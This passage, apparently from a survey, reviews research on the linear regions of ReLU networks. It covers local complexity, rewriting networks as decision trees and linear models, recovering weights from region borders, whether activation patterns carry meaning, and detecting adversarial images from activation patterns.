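Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, gave local complexity a definition that is easier to analyse. They add a small amount of random noise to every bias and compute the average density of boundaries at an input. Local complexity is the average of this density over the data. It is approximately the sum, over all units, of the average of

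(length of the preactivation's gradient) × (probability density of the noise that would bring the preactivation to zero)

counting only inputs where the unit can affect the output through active units. A unit contributes most when its preactivation is close to zero and changes quickly with the input.

The unit h3 in the seven-region network has a gradient of length √2 where h1 and h2 are both on. If only h3's bias receives noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, h3 contributes about 5.6 on its border at (0.5, 0.5), 0.76 at (0.4, 0.4) and 0.002 at (0.3, 0.3).

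Patel and Montúfar used the formula to relate local complexity to other properties of a network. Local complexity must be low if small changes in the input move each layer's output in only a few directions and the gradients aren't too large. Low local complexity limits how quickly the output changes near the data, unless the later layers greatly amplify small changes. A slowly changing output makes adversarial examples harder to find, which may explain why robustness improved when the boundaries moved away. Small weights also imply low local complexity, and Patel and Montúfar found that networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights typically had lower local complexity.

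Patel and Montúfar repeated the MNIST experiment with four layers of 200 units and 1,000 images. Late in training, local complexity and the average slope of the output both dropped as robustness rose. These quantities were less closely related in other settings. Patel and Montúfar leave a full account of how local complexity changes during training as an open problem.

This measure can drop even when no boundary has moved. Halving the weights and bias of h3 and doubling its output weight leaves the function and all the regions unchanged, but the same noise now shifts h3's boundary twice as far, and the contribution at (0.5, 0.5) falls from 5.6 to 2.8. Comparisons between networks, or between stages of training, can therefore partly reflect the size of the weights. This rescaling doesn't affect the pictures of exact regions.

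### Networks trained without labels

Self-supervised methods train a network without labels, usually by making it give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR and MoCo, also push the outputs for different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares these methods with three that use labels. It counts regions near the data on a plane through three images from different classes, using MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images.

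| Method | Uses labels | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss | Yes | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon | Yes | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | No | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | No | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | No | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
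| BYOL | No | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need far fewer regions for comparable accuracy. They suggest that training two versions of an image to give similar outputs encourages the versions to share activation patterns, which merges regions. They also suggest that pushing the outputs for different images apart creates new regions. This explanation fits their finding that the number of regions grew faster during training, on average, for the two contrastive methods than for SimSiam and BYOL.

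The claim about accuracy is harder to accept. Every self-supervised network was less accurate than every network trained with labels, sometimes by a wide margin. MoCo had about twice as many regions as SimCLR on MNIST and more than four times as many on FashionMNIST, but it was less accurate on both. Among the methods that use labels, the triplet loss was the most accurate on FashionMNIST, with about half as many regions as the classifier. The training method affects the number of regions on these planes, but that number is a poor predictor of accuracy. A plane through three images may also not represent the rest of the data.

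### Adding and removing regions

If more regions help a network learn, deliberately creating them should improve training. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) tested this in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* by penalizing large preactivations and gradually reducing the penalty during training. For a fixed preactivation gradient, a smaller preactivation places the unit's boundary closer to the input, so the boundary is more likely to divide the space around the data.

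They counted regions exactly for networks trained on 500 points in a square. The penalty increased the number of regions in both architectures they tried, with and without batch normalization, and test accuracy was higher for most of training. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the penalty improved accuracy early in training, but final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher.

Wei and colleagues didn't count regions on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the early improvement came from additional regions. A network can reduce the penalty by shrinking a unit's weights and bias together, which makes the preactivation smaller without moving the boundary. One of the ImageNet models, a vision transformer with smooth activation functions, also improved early in training even though it has no exact regions, so the penalty may help for some other reason.

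Plate and colleagues removed regions instead, working on networks whose weights were already fixed. Their method runs many sample inputs through the network and makes three changes:

- If a unit is off for at least 90% of the samples, the method lowers its bias until it is off for all of them, and then deletes it. It skips units that would need too large a shift.
- If two units in a layer have nearly proportional outputs and are almost always on together, it merges them.
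- If a unit is on for at least 90% of the samples, it raises the bias until the unit is always on, subject to the same limit.

After each change, the method adjusts the biases in the next layer to compensate for the average error. In a demonstration on a small network with random weights, the number of regions fell from 107 to 75, then 65, then 44. The reduced network's output was almost the same as the original's, with an R² of 0.998, so more than half of the regions contributed very little to the function. The network had only two inputs and was untrained, so this example doesn't show what share of a trained network's regions could be removed.

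### Neighbouring regions with nearly the same map

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba et al., 2022) found that many neighbouring regions in large trained networks are redundant because their affine maps are nearly the same.

Gamba and colleagues counted regions along straight paths between inputs. They computed how far each unit was from switching along the path, moved just past the nearest switch and repeated the calculation. This method can miss only regions shorter than a chosen minimum step, whereas earlier studies often checked the activation pattern at evenly spaced points and could miss any region between two of them. The method made it possible to count regions in ResNets, a family of deep image classifiers too large for most exact methods.

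For comparison, they measured the absolute deviation, which is the area between the output along a path and the straight line joining the output's values at the two ends. In the seven-region network, the output rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 along the path from (0, 0) to (2, 0). The straight line stays at 0, so the absolute deviation is the area of a triangle with base 2 and height 1, which is 1. If the output weight on h3 were −0.01 instead of −2, the path would still cross two regions, but the absolute deviation would be 0.005.

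Gamba and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR10 with 20% of the labels made incorrect. The density of regions rose steadily with width. Absolute deviation rose at first, then fell along with the test error once the networks were wide enough to fit all the training labels. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but behaved more like linear functions between inputs than networks of intermediate width did. Their additional boundaries mostly separated very similar affine maps.

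This is strong evidence against using the number of regions alone to measure the complexity of a trained network's function. The networks were much larger than those whose regions were counted exactly. However, the measurements covered only one-dimensional paths, and a function can be nearly linear along those paths and bend sharply elsewhere. Absolute deviation also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by 10 makes the deviation ten times larger without changing any predicted class.

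## Rewriting a network as a decision tree or a set of linear models

A count of regions leaves out what the network computes in each one. A full description would list every region with its affine map and give a rule for finding the region that contains a given input. A decision tree provides both by putting the input through a series of yes/no tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output or a formula for it.

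People can follow a small decision tree step by step, so several researchers have presented the conversion as a way to make neural networks interpretable. The conversion is exact, but the tree is usually much larger than the network, and its tests are hard to read because the tree is oblique: each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. An ordinary tree tests one input at a time, such as whether a borrower's income is above a threshold.

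### From units to tests

Each hidden unit becomes a test of whether that unit is on. The conversion goes through the layers in order:

1. For a first-layer unit, the test is w·x + b > 0, with the unit's own weights and bias.
2. The answers for the first layer fix the matrix D1, so each second-layer unit also becomes a test on x. Its effective weights are its row of W2·D1·W1, and its effective bias is its entry of W2·D1·b1 + b2.
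3. Later layers work the same way, with effective weights that depend on all the earlier answers.
4. After the last hidden unit, the answers form a complete activation pattern, and the leaf stores that pattern's affine map.

With N hidden units, the full tree is N tests deep and has 2^N leaves. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) gives an algorithm for building such a tree. The algorithm also handles leaky ReLU by multiplying an off unit's effective weights by leaky ReLU's small slope instead of zero. A classifier needs a few more tests at the end to find the largest output.

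The seven-region network becomes a tree with three levels of tests, one each for h1, h2 and h3:

| x1 > 0? | x2 > 0? | Test for h3 | Leaf if yes | Leaf if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x1 + x2 > 1 | 2 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 |
| yes | no | x1 > 1 | 2 − x1 | x1 |
| no | yes | x2 > 1 | 2 − x2 | x2 |
| no | no | −1 > 0 | 2 | 0 |

The leaf with the constant 2 belongs to the impossible pattern (off, off, on), so no input reaches it. Removing this leaf and the test directly above it reduces the tree to six tests and seven leaves. A tree with one affine map per leaf needs at least seven leaves, because the network uses seven different maps.

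Villani and McBurney (2023) proved in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* that every feedforward ReLU network has an equivalent tree of this type. They call such trees white-box models that let people fully understand a network's global behaviour, but note that finding and storing all the regions is difficult.

### Two toy networks

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, converted two very small networks into trees. The first had four hidden units and was fitted to y = x². Its full tree has 16 leaves, which pruning reduces to 5. The input is a single number, so the pruned tree cuts the number line at four thresholds. The network's output is a straight line on each of the two outermost pieces, while x² keeps getting steeper, so the tree makes it easy to see that the network must fail for inputs far from zero.

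This tree stores 14 numbers (four thresholds, plus a slope and a constant for each leaf), and the network stores 13. The tree needs an average of 2.6 comparisons and 2 arithmetic operations per input, while the network needs 4 comparisons and 16 arithmetic operations. The second network separated two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Its tree also needs less than half as much arithmetic as the network, but it stores 39 numbers, compared with 15 for the network.

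The tree's advantage doesn't extend to large networks. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units implies 2^64 branches. Pruning would leave at most 2,081 of them if the network had two inputs, but might remove none if it had 64 or more.

The first version of the paper concluded that neural networks are interpretable by design and that the view of them as black boxes is "obsolete". The final version, posted two weeks later, dropped this claim.

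### Trees for controllers

Controllers for simple machines often have only a few inputs, so they are good candidates for conversion. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted controllers for the simulated tasks MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and CartPole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole.

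Their algorithm never builds the full tree. Before adding a test, it uses linear programs to check whether both answers are possible given the earlier ones. One of the car controllers has two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, so its full tree would have 2^64 leaves. But the hyperplane formula limits each layer to cutting an existing region into at most 529 parts, so the network has at most about 280,000 activation regions. Every conversion took less than a minute. The smallest controller, with one hidden unit, became a tree with three leaves.

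Chang and colleagues prove that, for fixed numbers of inputs, layers and outputs, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. The exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers. The tree's size is therefore manageable for MountainCar, which has two inputs, and CartPole, which has four, but not when the input is an image or a language model's hidden vector.

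These trees were meant for verification, such as proving that the car reaches the top from every starting point in some range. Verification was up to 21 times faster with the tree than with the network for MountainCar, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. A program reads these trees, so it doesn't matter much whether a person can read them.

To get controllers that people could understand, Orfanos and Lelis trained a network with a single hidden unit on a version of the mountain car task and rewrote it as a decision tree with one test. After they dropped the terms that hardly mattered, the policy was simply to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. This rule earned an average reward of 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the exact tree. A score of 90 counts as solving the task.

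Harder tasks needed more units. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, trees six tests deep earned an average reward of 7,741, while networks with 32 hidden units earned 11,428. A full tree for 32 units has about 4.3 billion leaves. Keeping only the paths used in 100 trials reduced this to about 2,000 for HalfCheetah, and to between about 200 and 5,000 across eight tasks. Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they assumed their trees were interpretable without testing this. The assumption is reasonable for the one-sentence car policy but doubtful for a list of 2,000 formulas.

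### Training a tree as a network

Lee and Jaakkola (2019) did the reverse in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, using networks to train trees. Oblique trees are difficult to train directly because a weighted sum can split a data set in a great many ways, and a tree has no useful gradients to guide the choice. A ReLU network's derivatives with respect to its input are constant within each region, so a model that computes its output from these derivatives is also constant on each region, like a tree whose leaves hold fixed values.

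In one construction, the network has M layers of one unit each, and each unit receives the original input and the outputs of all earlier units. This network corresponds to a tree with M levels, 2^M − 1 tests and 2^M leaves, so twelve units replace 4,095 tests. Conversely, any oblique tree with T levels can be converted into a network with one layer of 2^T − 1 units and a lookup table. These networks and oblique trees can represent the same functions, but one representation may be exponentially larger than the other.

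The network is smaller than the written-out tree because its tests share weights. Lee and Jaakkola prove that if two paths differ in their answer to only one earlier test, the weights of their next tests differ by a multiple of that earlier test's weights. In the seven-region network, for example, the test for h3 has weights (1, 1) where h1 and h2 are both on, and (1, 0) where only h1 is on. The difference is (0, 1), the weight vector of h2. These tests appear in the tree as unrelated rules, although both come from h3.

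Shared weights also seem to help the model generalise. On a data set of 41,127 molecules labelled for activity against HIV, the method reached an AUC of 0.728, while the best of three other methods for training a single tree reached 0.636. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. As the trees grew deeper, the other methods soon overfitted, but this one kept improving. A random forest, which averages many ordinary trees, did better than all of them, at 0.796.

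### Linear models for the regions that data reach

A tree covers the whole input space, including regions that no real input enters. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) avoided most of the work of computing these regions by handling only those that contain training examples. Their method, OpenBox, runs every training example through the network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, it stores the region's linear classifier and the inequalities that define the region. On 20,000 training points, a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units used only 266 of about 4.2 million conceivable patterns.

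In an OpenBox explanation, the classifier's weights show which inputs favour each class, and the region's sides show why the example belongs to that region. Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's approximations were sometimes far off. About half of the test images received exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour, while the explanations for the rest could change at a region's border.

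The weights OpenBox extracted were exact but not easy to read. For a network that told coats from pullovers, they formed a cluttered picture. Chu and colleagues then trained a network whose own weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. The weights extracted from this network clearly highlighted collars and shoulders, and its test accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 86.8% for the first network. OpenBox extracted the weights in the same way from both networks, so the improvement in readability came from the constraint on training.

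In the constrained network, a single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its linear classifier was right on 89.4% of them. That classifier would therefore get at least 88% of the whole training set right, compared with 84.7% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Most of the network's advantage in training accuracy thus comes from better weights for one linear classifier. Chu and colleagues interpret the regions as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which putting a few awkward images in other regions lets a linear classifier separate the rest, but this division seems to matter less than they think.

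### Merging the linear models

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, extracted linear models in the same way and then tried to reduce their number. Most of the regions they found contained a single training example or examples of only one class. For a credit data set with 35 inputs and about 7,900 training cases, they found 7,423 regions, so nearly every case had its own linear model. Such a model gives the exact slope of the network at one point but doesn't summarise how the network treats any group of people.

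To merge the models, Sudjianto and colleagues group neighbouring regions with similar coefficients, add the smallest groups to larger ones nearby, and fit a new linear model to the data in each group. The merged models no longer reproduce the network exactly. The table gives the regions from one network per data set and the merging results averaged over 100 runs. A lower mean squared error (MSE) is better.

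| Data | Inputs | Regions with training data | Groups after merging | Test result, network → merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy wave | 1 | 64 | 10.3 | MSE 0.049 → 0.072 |
| Two concentric circles | 2 | 530 | 9.4 | AUC 0.917 → 0.872 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 155 | 4.0 | MSE 0.0074 → 0.0079 |
| Credit | 35 | 7,423 | 1.6 | AUC 0.800 → 0.805 |

Merging made predictions worse on the two artificial data sets, where the correct function is strongly curved. On the credit data, it often left a single group, and the result predicted slightly better than the network. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude that a deep network is needlessly complicated for this data and that logistic regression is enough. This finding is useful, but it explains more about the data than about what the network had learned.

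They also studied home loans, using 55 variables to predict which borrowers would default. A network with two layers of five units had 62 regions. Merging reduced these to three, and the test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839. The three groups roughly matched borrowers of middle, low and high credit quality. Credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value mattered most in the middle group, which held 85% of the loans. In the low group, the most important variable was whether borrowers were already behind on payments.

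These descriptions make sense to a lender, but the division into groups may not be needed for accuracy. When Sudjianto and colleagues applied the middle group's model to all the training loans, its AUC was 0.854, compared with 0.853 for the three models together.

### Reading one path

Explaining one prediction requires reading only the path that the input follows through the tree, but that path can include a test for every unit in the network. For a ReLU layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 units, a path contains 3,072 tests with 768 weights each, or about 2.4 million numbers, which are the entries of the layer's weight matrix. Leaving out tests that don't form a side of the region would shorten the path, but by Gaines and Bi's result on neighbours, a region could still have up to 1,536 sides on average.

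The tests also become harder to read in deeper layers. Orfanos and Lelis point out that a training penalty can push many first-layer weights to zero, so that each test involves only a few inputs. In later layers, the effective weights are sums over many paths through the network, which are less likely to be zero. Even a short test is only informative if its inputs are meaningful. A lender can understand a threshold on credit score and loan size, but individual pixels of a photograph or entries of a language model's hidden vector have no comparable meaning.

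Aytekin also observes that some possible leaves contain no training data. Removing them makes the tree smaller but, unlike removing impossible leaves, can change the output for a new input. They may be worth keeping, because an input that reaches one is a sign that the network is extrapolating. In the credit network, almost every training case had its own region, so many new applicants would probably fall into regions with no training cases.

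A region's linear model can also mislead when people use it to compare inputs from different regions. Villani and McBurney use these models to compute SHAP values, which divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline prediction among the input features. Within one region, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. This formula requires every input that mixes feature values from the original input and the baseline to lie in the same region.

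For example, the seven-region network outputs 0.4 at both (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2), so if the second point is the baseline, there is no difference to divide between the inputs. The map at (0.8, 0.8) has slope (−1, −1), so the formula would give each input a share of −0.6. The correct share of each is 0, because raising an input increases the output by 0.6 if it is raised first and reduces it by 0.6 if it is raised second, which averages to 0.

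### Recovering the weights from the borders

An exact rewriting may not remove any information. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that the arrangement of a network's linear regions can reveal its architecture, weights and biases. It can't reveal the order of the units within a layer, or the scale of each unit, because the unit's outgoing weights can compensate for a change in scale. Their algorithm uses only the network's outputs for chosen inputs, and it succeeded on both trained and untrained networks.

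In the seven-region network, for example, the output changes slope along three borders. Two are straight lines, x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, so they belong to first-layer units. The third bends where it crosses the other two, so it belongs to a later unit, h3. To the left of x1 = 0, this border doesn't depend on x1, so h1 is off there. Where h1 and h2 are both on, the border is x1 + x2 = 1, so h3 gives them equal weight. The change in slope across the border there, (−2, −2), then shows how strongly h3 affects the output.

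This method depends on neighbouring regions having different affine maps, as *Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) explains. The method would miss the border of h3, for example, if the output weight on h3 were 0.

Grillo and Montúfar showed that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that can in principle be recovered from the network's function, except for the order and scale of the units. An open set has positive volume, so the recoverable weights aren't isolated special cases. The "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't show that most weights within an architecture can be recovered.

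They also found open sets of weights that can't be determined from the function, even though no unit can be removed. One version of the seven-region network is an example. Its second layer consists of h3 and a unit that passes on the sum h1 + h2. That unit can compute ReLU(h1 + h2 + c) for any positive c, as long as the output subtracts c. The unit is always on, so changing c doesn't change the function or its borders. A two-layer network still needs the unit, because h3 alone can't produce the ridge.

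When the function does determine the weights, up to the order and scale of the units, any exact description of the function contains the same information as the weights. A tree can need more numbers to hold that information. For example, the pruned tree for the seven-region network has six tests and seven leaves with three numbers each, 39 in total, while the network's three units and output need only 13. Any description of such a network shorter than its weights has to leave something out, as the merged loan models and the one-sentence car policy did.

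## What activation patterns reveal about meaning

Activation patterns can help researchers interpret a network even when they cannot interpret the affine map for each pattern. If a network gives similar patterns to inputs with similar meanings, researchers can group inputs by pattern and see what each group has in common.

### Patterns of handwritten digits

In *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST, ran the 10,000 test images through it, and recorded which of the 1,000 units in the last hidden layer were on for each image. They then used t-SNE, which places similar items close together, to plot the patterns in two dimensions. The patterns formed ten clear clusters, one for each digit, while those from the same layer of an untrained network had no visible structure. Some misclassified images,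 such as 4s that the network classified as 9s, had patterns in the wrong cluster.

A nearest-neighbour method was used to measure how much information the patterns contain about the digits. It classified each test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar patterns, comparing only their zeros and ones. On this easy task, it made 158 errors, compared with 161 for the network's own output.

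Using activation patterns reduced accuracy on harder tasks. For these tasks, Srivastava and colleagues mostly used maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, so the pattern records which sum was largest. The table gives test errors. Those in the last three columns come from the same nearest-neighbour method, applied to different descriptions of the last hidden layer.

| Data | Network's output | Activations | Sums before the maximum | Patterns |
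|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.16% | – | 1.21% | 1.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.94% | 9.63% | 10.11% | 11.36% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.49% | 37.54% | 41.37% | 43.63% |

On CIFAR-100, replacing activations with patterns lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Srivastava and colleagues report a drop of 2.26 points because they compare the patterns with the sums rather than the activations. They expected the gap to close as networks improved, since on ImageNet it was smaller for the better of two networks. They didn't make the same comparison for the ReLU network, so we can't tell from its 158 errors whether the activations would have done better.

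In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) found that almost every training image had its own linear region, but images of the same class had similar activation patterns. In five convolutional networks trained on MNIST, classifying images by the nearest neighbours of their patterns gave the right digit at least 98.6% of the time. K-means clustering of the patterns was between 98.3% and 99.95% accurate in four of the networks, but only 69.9% accurate in the fifth. If regions carry meaning in networks like these, each meaning must correspond to a group of regions rather than a single one.

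He and colleagues also found that random inputs often shared a pattern, and they suggest that training shrinks the regions around real data. The comparison is not quite fair, because their random inputs came from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, while an MNIST image with pixel values between 0 and 1 typically has a length of about 9. Points so close together would share patterns more often even if all regions were the same size. They also measured region diameters directly and found them smaller around MNIST images than around random inputs, which is better evidence.

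### Names for regions and pathways

Black and colleagues based their polytope lens on the idea that groups of regions carry meaning. They propose that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar affine maps. A network that needs to treat two inputs alike can send them to nearby regions. They also point out that an activation pattern over several consecutive layers identifies both a region and the pathway through those layers, because it lists the units that pass a signal on.

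This proposal needs a measure of how similar two regions are. Comparing their affine maps directly means comparing large matrices, so Black and colleagues use the Hamming distance, the number of units whose state differs between two activation patterns. Neighbouring regions normally differ in one unit and share the rest of the pathway, so Black and colleagues expect a small Hamming distance to mean similar affine maps on average, provided that no units have unusually large weights.

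### Testing the Hamming distance

When two patterns differ only within one layer, each unit that switches adds or subtracts a column times a row, by the formula of Grillo and Montúfar. The size of this change is the length of the column times the length of the row. If the changes are all of similar size and point in unrelated directions, the squared difference between the two maps grows in proportion to the number of units that switched, so the Hamming distance is a good proxy for how much the maps differ.

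The seven-region network doesn't meet them. The table compares the slopes of all 21 pairs of regions.

| Units that differ | Pairs | Average distance between slopes | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.43 | 1 to 2.83 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.69 | 1 to 2.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The Hamming distance between activation patterns is almost no guide to how much the slopes differ here. The two most different maps, with slopes (1, 1) and (−1, −1), belong to neighbouring regions on either side of the ridge. The difference comes from the combined effect of the weights before and after a unit, not from an unusually large weight, since no weight in the network exceeds 2 in absolute value. Changing the output weight on h3 to 0 would make the same two maps identical, but their patterns would still be at a Hamming distance of 1.

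Three units are too few for an argument about averages. The proxy may work much better with thousands, but this would have to be measured. Black and colleagues suggest measuring the difference between two maps by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, but none of their three tests compares this norm with the Hamming distance.

Others use the Hamming distance between activation patterns to estimate how far apart regions lie. Jamil, King and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, point out that it is a lower bound on the number of borders between two regions, since each crossing switches one unit. They also state that regions whose patterns differ in one unit are always neighbours, which is not quite right. A counterexample is a unit h = ReLU(x) followed by a unit ReLU(2h − x − 1), which receives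 x through a skip connection and equals ReLU(|x| − 1). At x = −2 only the second unit is on, and at x = 2 both are. The patterns differ in one unit, but moving between the two points crosses three borders, at −1, 0 and 1.

The proxy can still preserve the broad shape of a data set. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) describes an experiment with a small network and data arranged in a circle. The data fell into 41 regions, and linking the patterns that differed in at most four units produced a clear loop.

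### Clusters with one meaning

Black and colleagues derived three predictions from their view. The first is that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several groups of regions, each with a single meaning.

They first looked for such groups by clustering activations from the image classifier InceptionV1 and the MLP layers of GPT-2 with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and leaves outliers unassigned. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the binary patterns by Hamming distance also worked. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, one cluster contained "http" and "https", and in later layers another contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Patterns that covered several layers formed clusters for decimal points, spans of time, and references to figures and tables.

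Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that activation patterns work at all, since they contain no magnitudes. They explain that each entry in a pattern is an inequality, and together the inequalities confine the activation to a small part of the space.

Another explanation is that patterns may cluster by meaning because the vectors that enter the layer already do. A random hyperplane through the origin separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. In a layer of 3,072 random units without biases, two vectors 60 degrees apart would therefore have patterns that differ in about 1,024 units. The number of differing units gives an estimate of the angle, even if the layer is untrained. This is consistent with the digit experiments, in which Srivastava and colleagues saw some structure in the patterns of an untrained first layer.

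Telling these explanations apart would require comparing pattern clusters with activation clusters on the same inputs, and repeating both clusterings for an untrained network. Black and colleagues show examples of each kind of cluster but don't score them against each other. They also don't report what share of the clusters had one meaning, and they don't have people judge the clusters without knowing where they came from.

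Clusters with one meaning are only part of the prediction. As Black and colleagues say, a network is roughly smooth, so a small enough piece of activation space should have a single meaning on almost any view. The prediction about directions is more distinctive, and the results were less favourable to regions. In a strong version of their view, directions would cross many borders and might change meaning along the way. To find directions to test, Black and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates activations as sums of a fixed set of directions, with no negative amounts. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small and looked at the tokens whose activations were best aligned with each one. Most of the directions appeared to have one meaning, and the same was true in InceptionV1. They conclude that the affine maps in a layer are similar enough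 for some directions to keep their meaning throughout.

The test is weaker than it looks because it measured alignment by cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, and displayed only the best-aligned tokens. A direction whose meaning changed with its strength could have passed.

The GPT-2 patterns also don't identify linear regions. GPT-2 uses GELU, so a pattern records only the signs of the preactivations. The layer's map is smooth across the hyperplanes where the signs change and isn't affine between them, so inputs with the same sign pattern don't share one affine map. Soft codes are an attempt to repair this. The GPT-2 clusters are evidence that signs carry information about meaning, not that linear regions do. InceptionV1 uses ReLU and is a proper test case, although it also contains max-pooling, whose borders don't appear in a ReLU pattern. Black and colleagues tested their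 other two predictions only on InceptionV1.

### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction is that a network places more boundaries between inputs with different meanings than between inputs with the same meaning. Black and colleagues compared the activations of two images in one layer and counted how many units from that layer to the output differed in state. They then divided this count by the Euclidean distance between the activations to get a density of boundaries, because images of different classes also tend to produce activations further apart.

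The density was lower between images of the same class. The difference was small but very unlikely to be due to chance (t-test, t = −14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The bar chart makes it look larger because its axis starts at 80%. The difference grew in layers closer to the output and was absent in an untrained network.

Dividing by the distance probably made the test harder to pass. The number of units that differ can't exceed the number of units in the network, so it tends to level off for activations that are far apart. This lowers the measured density for distant pairs, which are more often from different classes.

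Comparing only the endpoints misses any unit that switches and then switches back. Black and colleagues therefore also followed curved paths between activations and estimated the density at each point from 150 random samples nearby. In one early layer, the density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed often, but they describe the trend as relatively weak. In later layers, the density fell along the path and varied less.

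The second prediction did well overall, and it agrees with Humayun and colleagues' pictures, in which region boundaries gathered around the decision boundary late in training. The prediction was not very risky, though, because a classifier's output has to change somewhere between two classes, and a ReLU network can change its slope only at region boundaries. The experiment also measured meaning by class labels, so it doesn't show that groups of regions correspond to the parts of a picture, such as fur or a wheel, that interpretability researchers usually call features.

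### Scaling an activation

Black and colleagues also wanted to know how far an activation can grow or shrink before its direction changes meaning. Their third prediction is that these limits lie where polytope boundaries are dense, so the network's predicted class should tend to change where an activation crosses many boundaries.

They scaled activations in inception3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, and plotted the density of boundaries alongside the class scores. The density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation. The same peak appeared for directions made of random noise, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled activations up, the density fell, yet the predicted class still changed many times. They count this as partial support and suggest that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

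The geometry explains both parts of the result for large activations. A ray from the origin crosses each first-layer hyperplane at most once and later borders finitely many times, so beyond some distance it crosses no more borders. The class can still change there because the output is affine within a region, not constant. For example, suppose the class in the seven-region network depends on whether y is positive. Along the line x1 = x2, the last border is at (0.5, 0.5), where h3 turns on, but the class changes at (1, 1), where no unit switches.

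The upper limit of a direction's meaning can lie inside a single region, so finding it requires the region's affine map as well as its borders. Counting the borders can't replace knowing the map.

### Detecting altered images

Adversarial images are a more practical test of activation patterns. The network predicts a different class for an adversarial image than for the original, so the two images' activations must differ somewhere in the network. Jamil and colleagues looked for this difference in ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 6.3 million ReLU units in 17 layers.

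The researchers used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and altered each one with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. From 40,000 pairs, they selected the units that were usually on for the originals and off for the altered images, or the reverse. They then used a vote of these units to decide whether each new image had been altered. With a threshold of 77% for "usually", only five units qualified, but they gave an accuracy of 83%. With a threshold of 54%, many more qualified, and accuracy was 89.8% on test images. A detector built the same way reached 90.8% on DAmageNet, a set of images made by a different attack.

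These accuracies come from sets with equal numbers of ordinary and altered images. The FGSM detector caught 96% of the altered images in the validation set but also flagged 14% of the ordinary ones. If only one image in a thousand were adversarial, more than 99% of the images it flagged would be ordinary.

It is also unclear what the units respond to. The second ReLU layer supplied more of the selected units than any other layer. Units so close to the input may detect the texture of the added noise rather than a change in how the network classifies the image. Testing them on random noise of the same strength would be a good control. Jamil and colleagues ask whether the method detects adversarial images specifically or any unusual image, and they leave the comparison with existing detectors to future work. A vote using the same units' real-valued activations would show whether reducing them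 to on and off helps.

A follow-up, *Hamming Similarity and Graph Laplacians for Class Partitioning and Adversarial Image Detection* (Jamil, Liu and colleagues, 2023), compares whole activation patterns by their Hamming similarity. It reports above 95% accuracy both in detecting adversarial images and in separating two classes by their patterns in the last ReLU layer.

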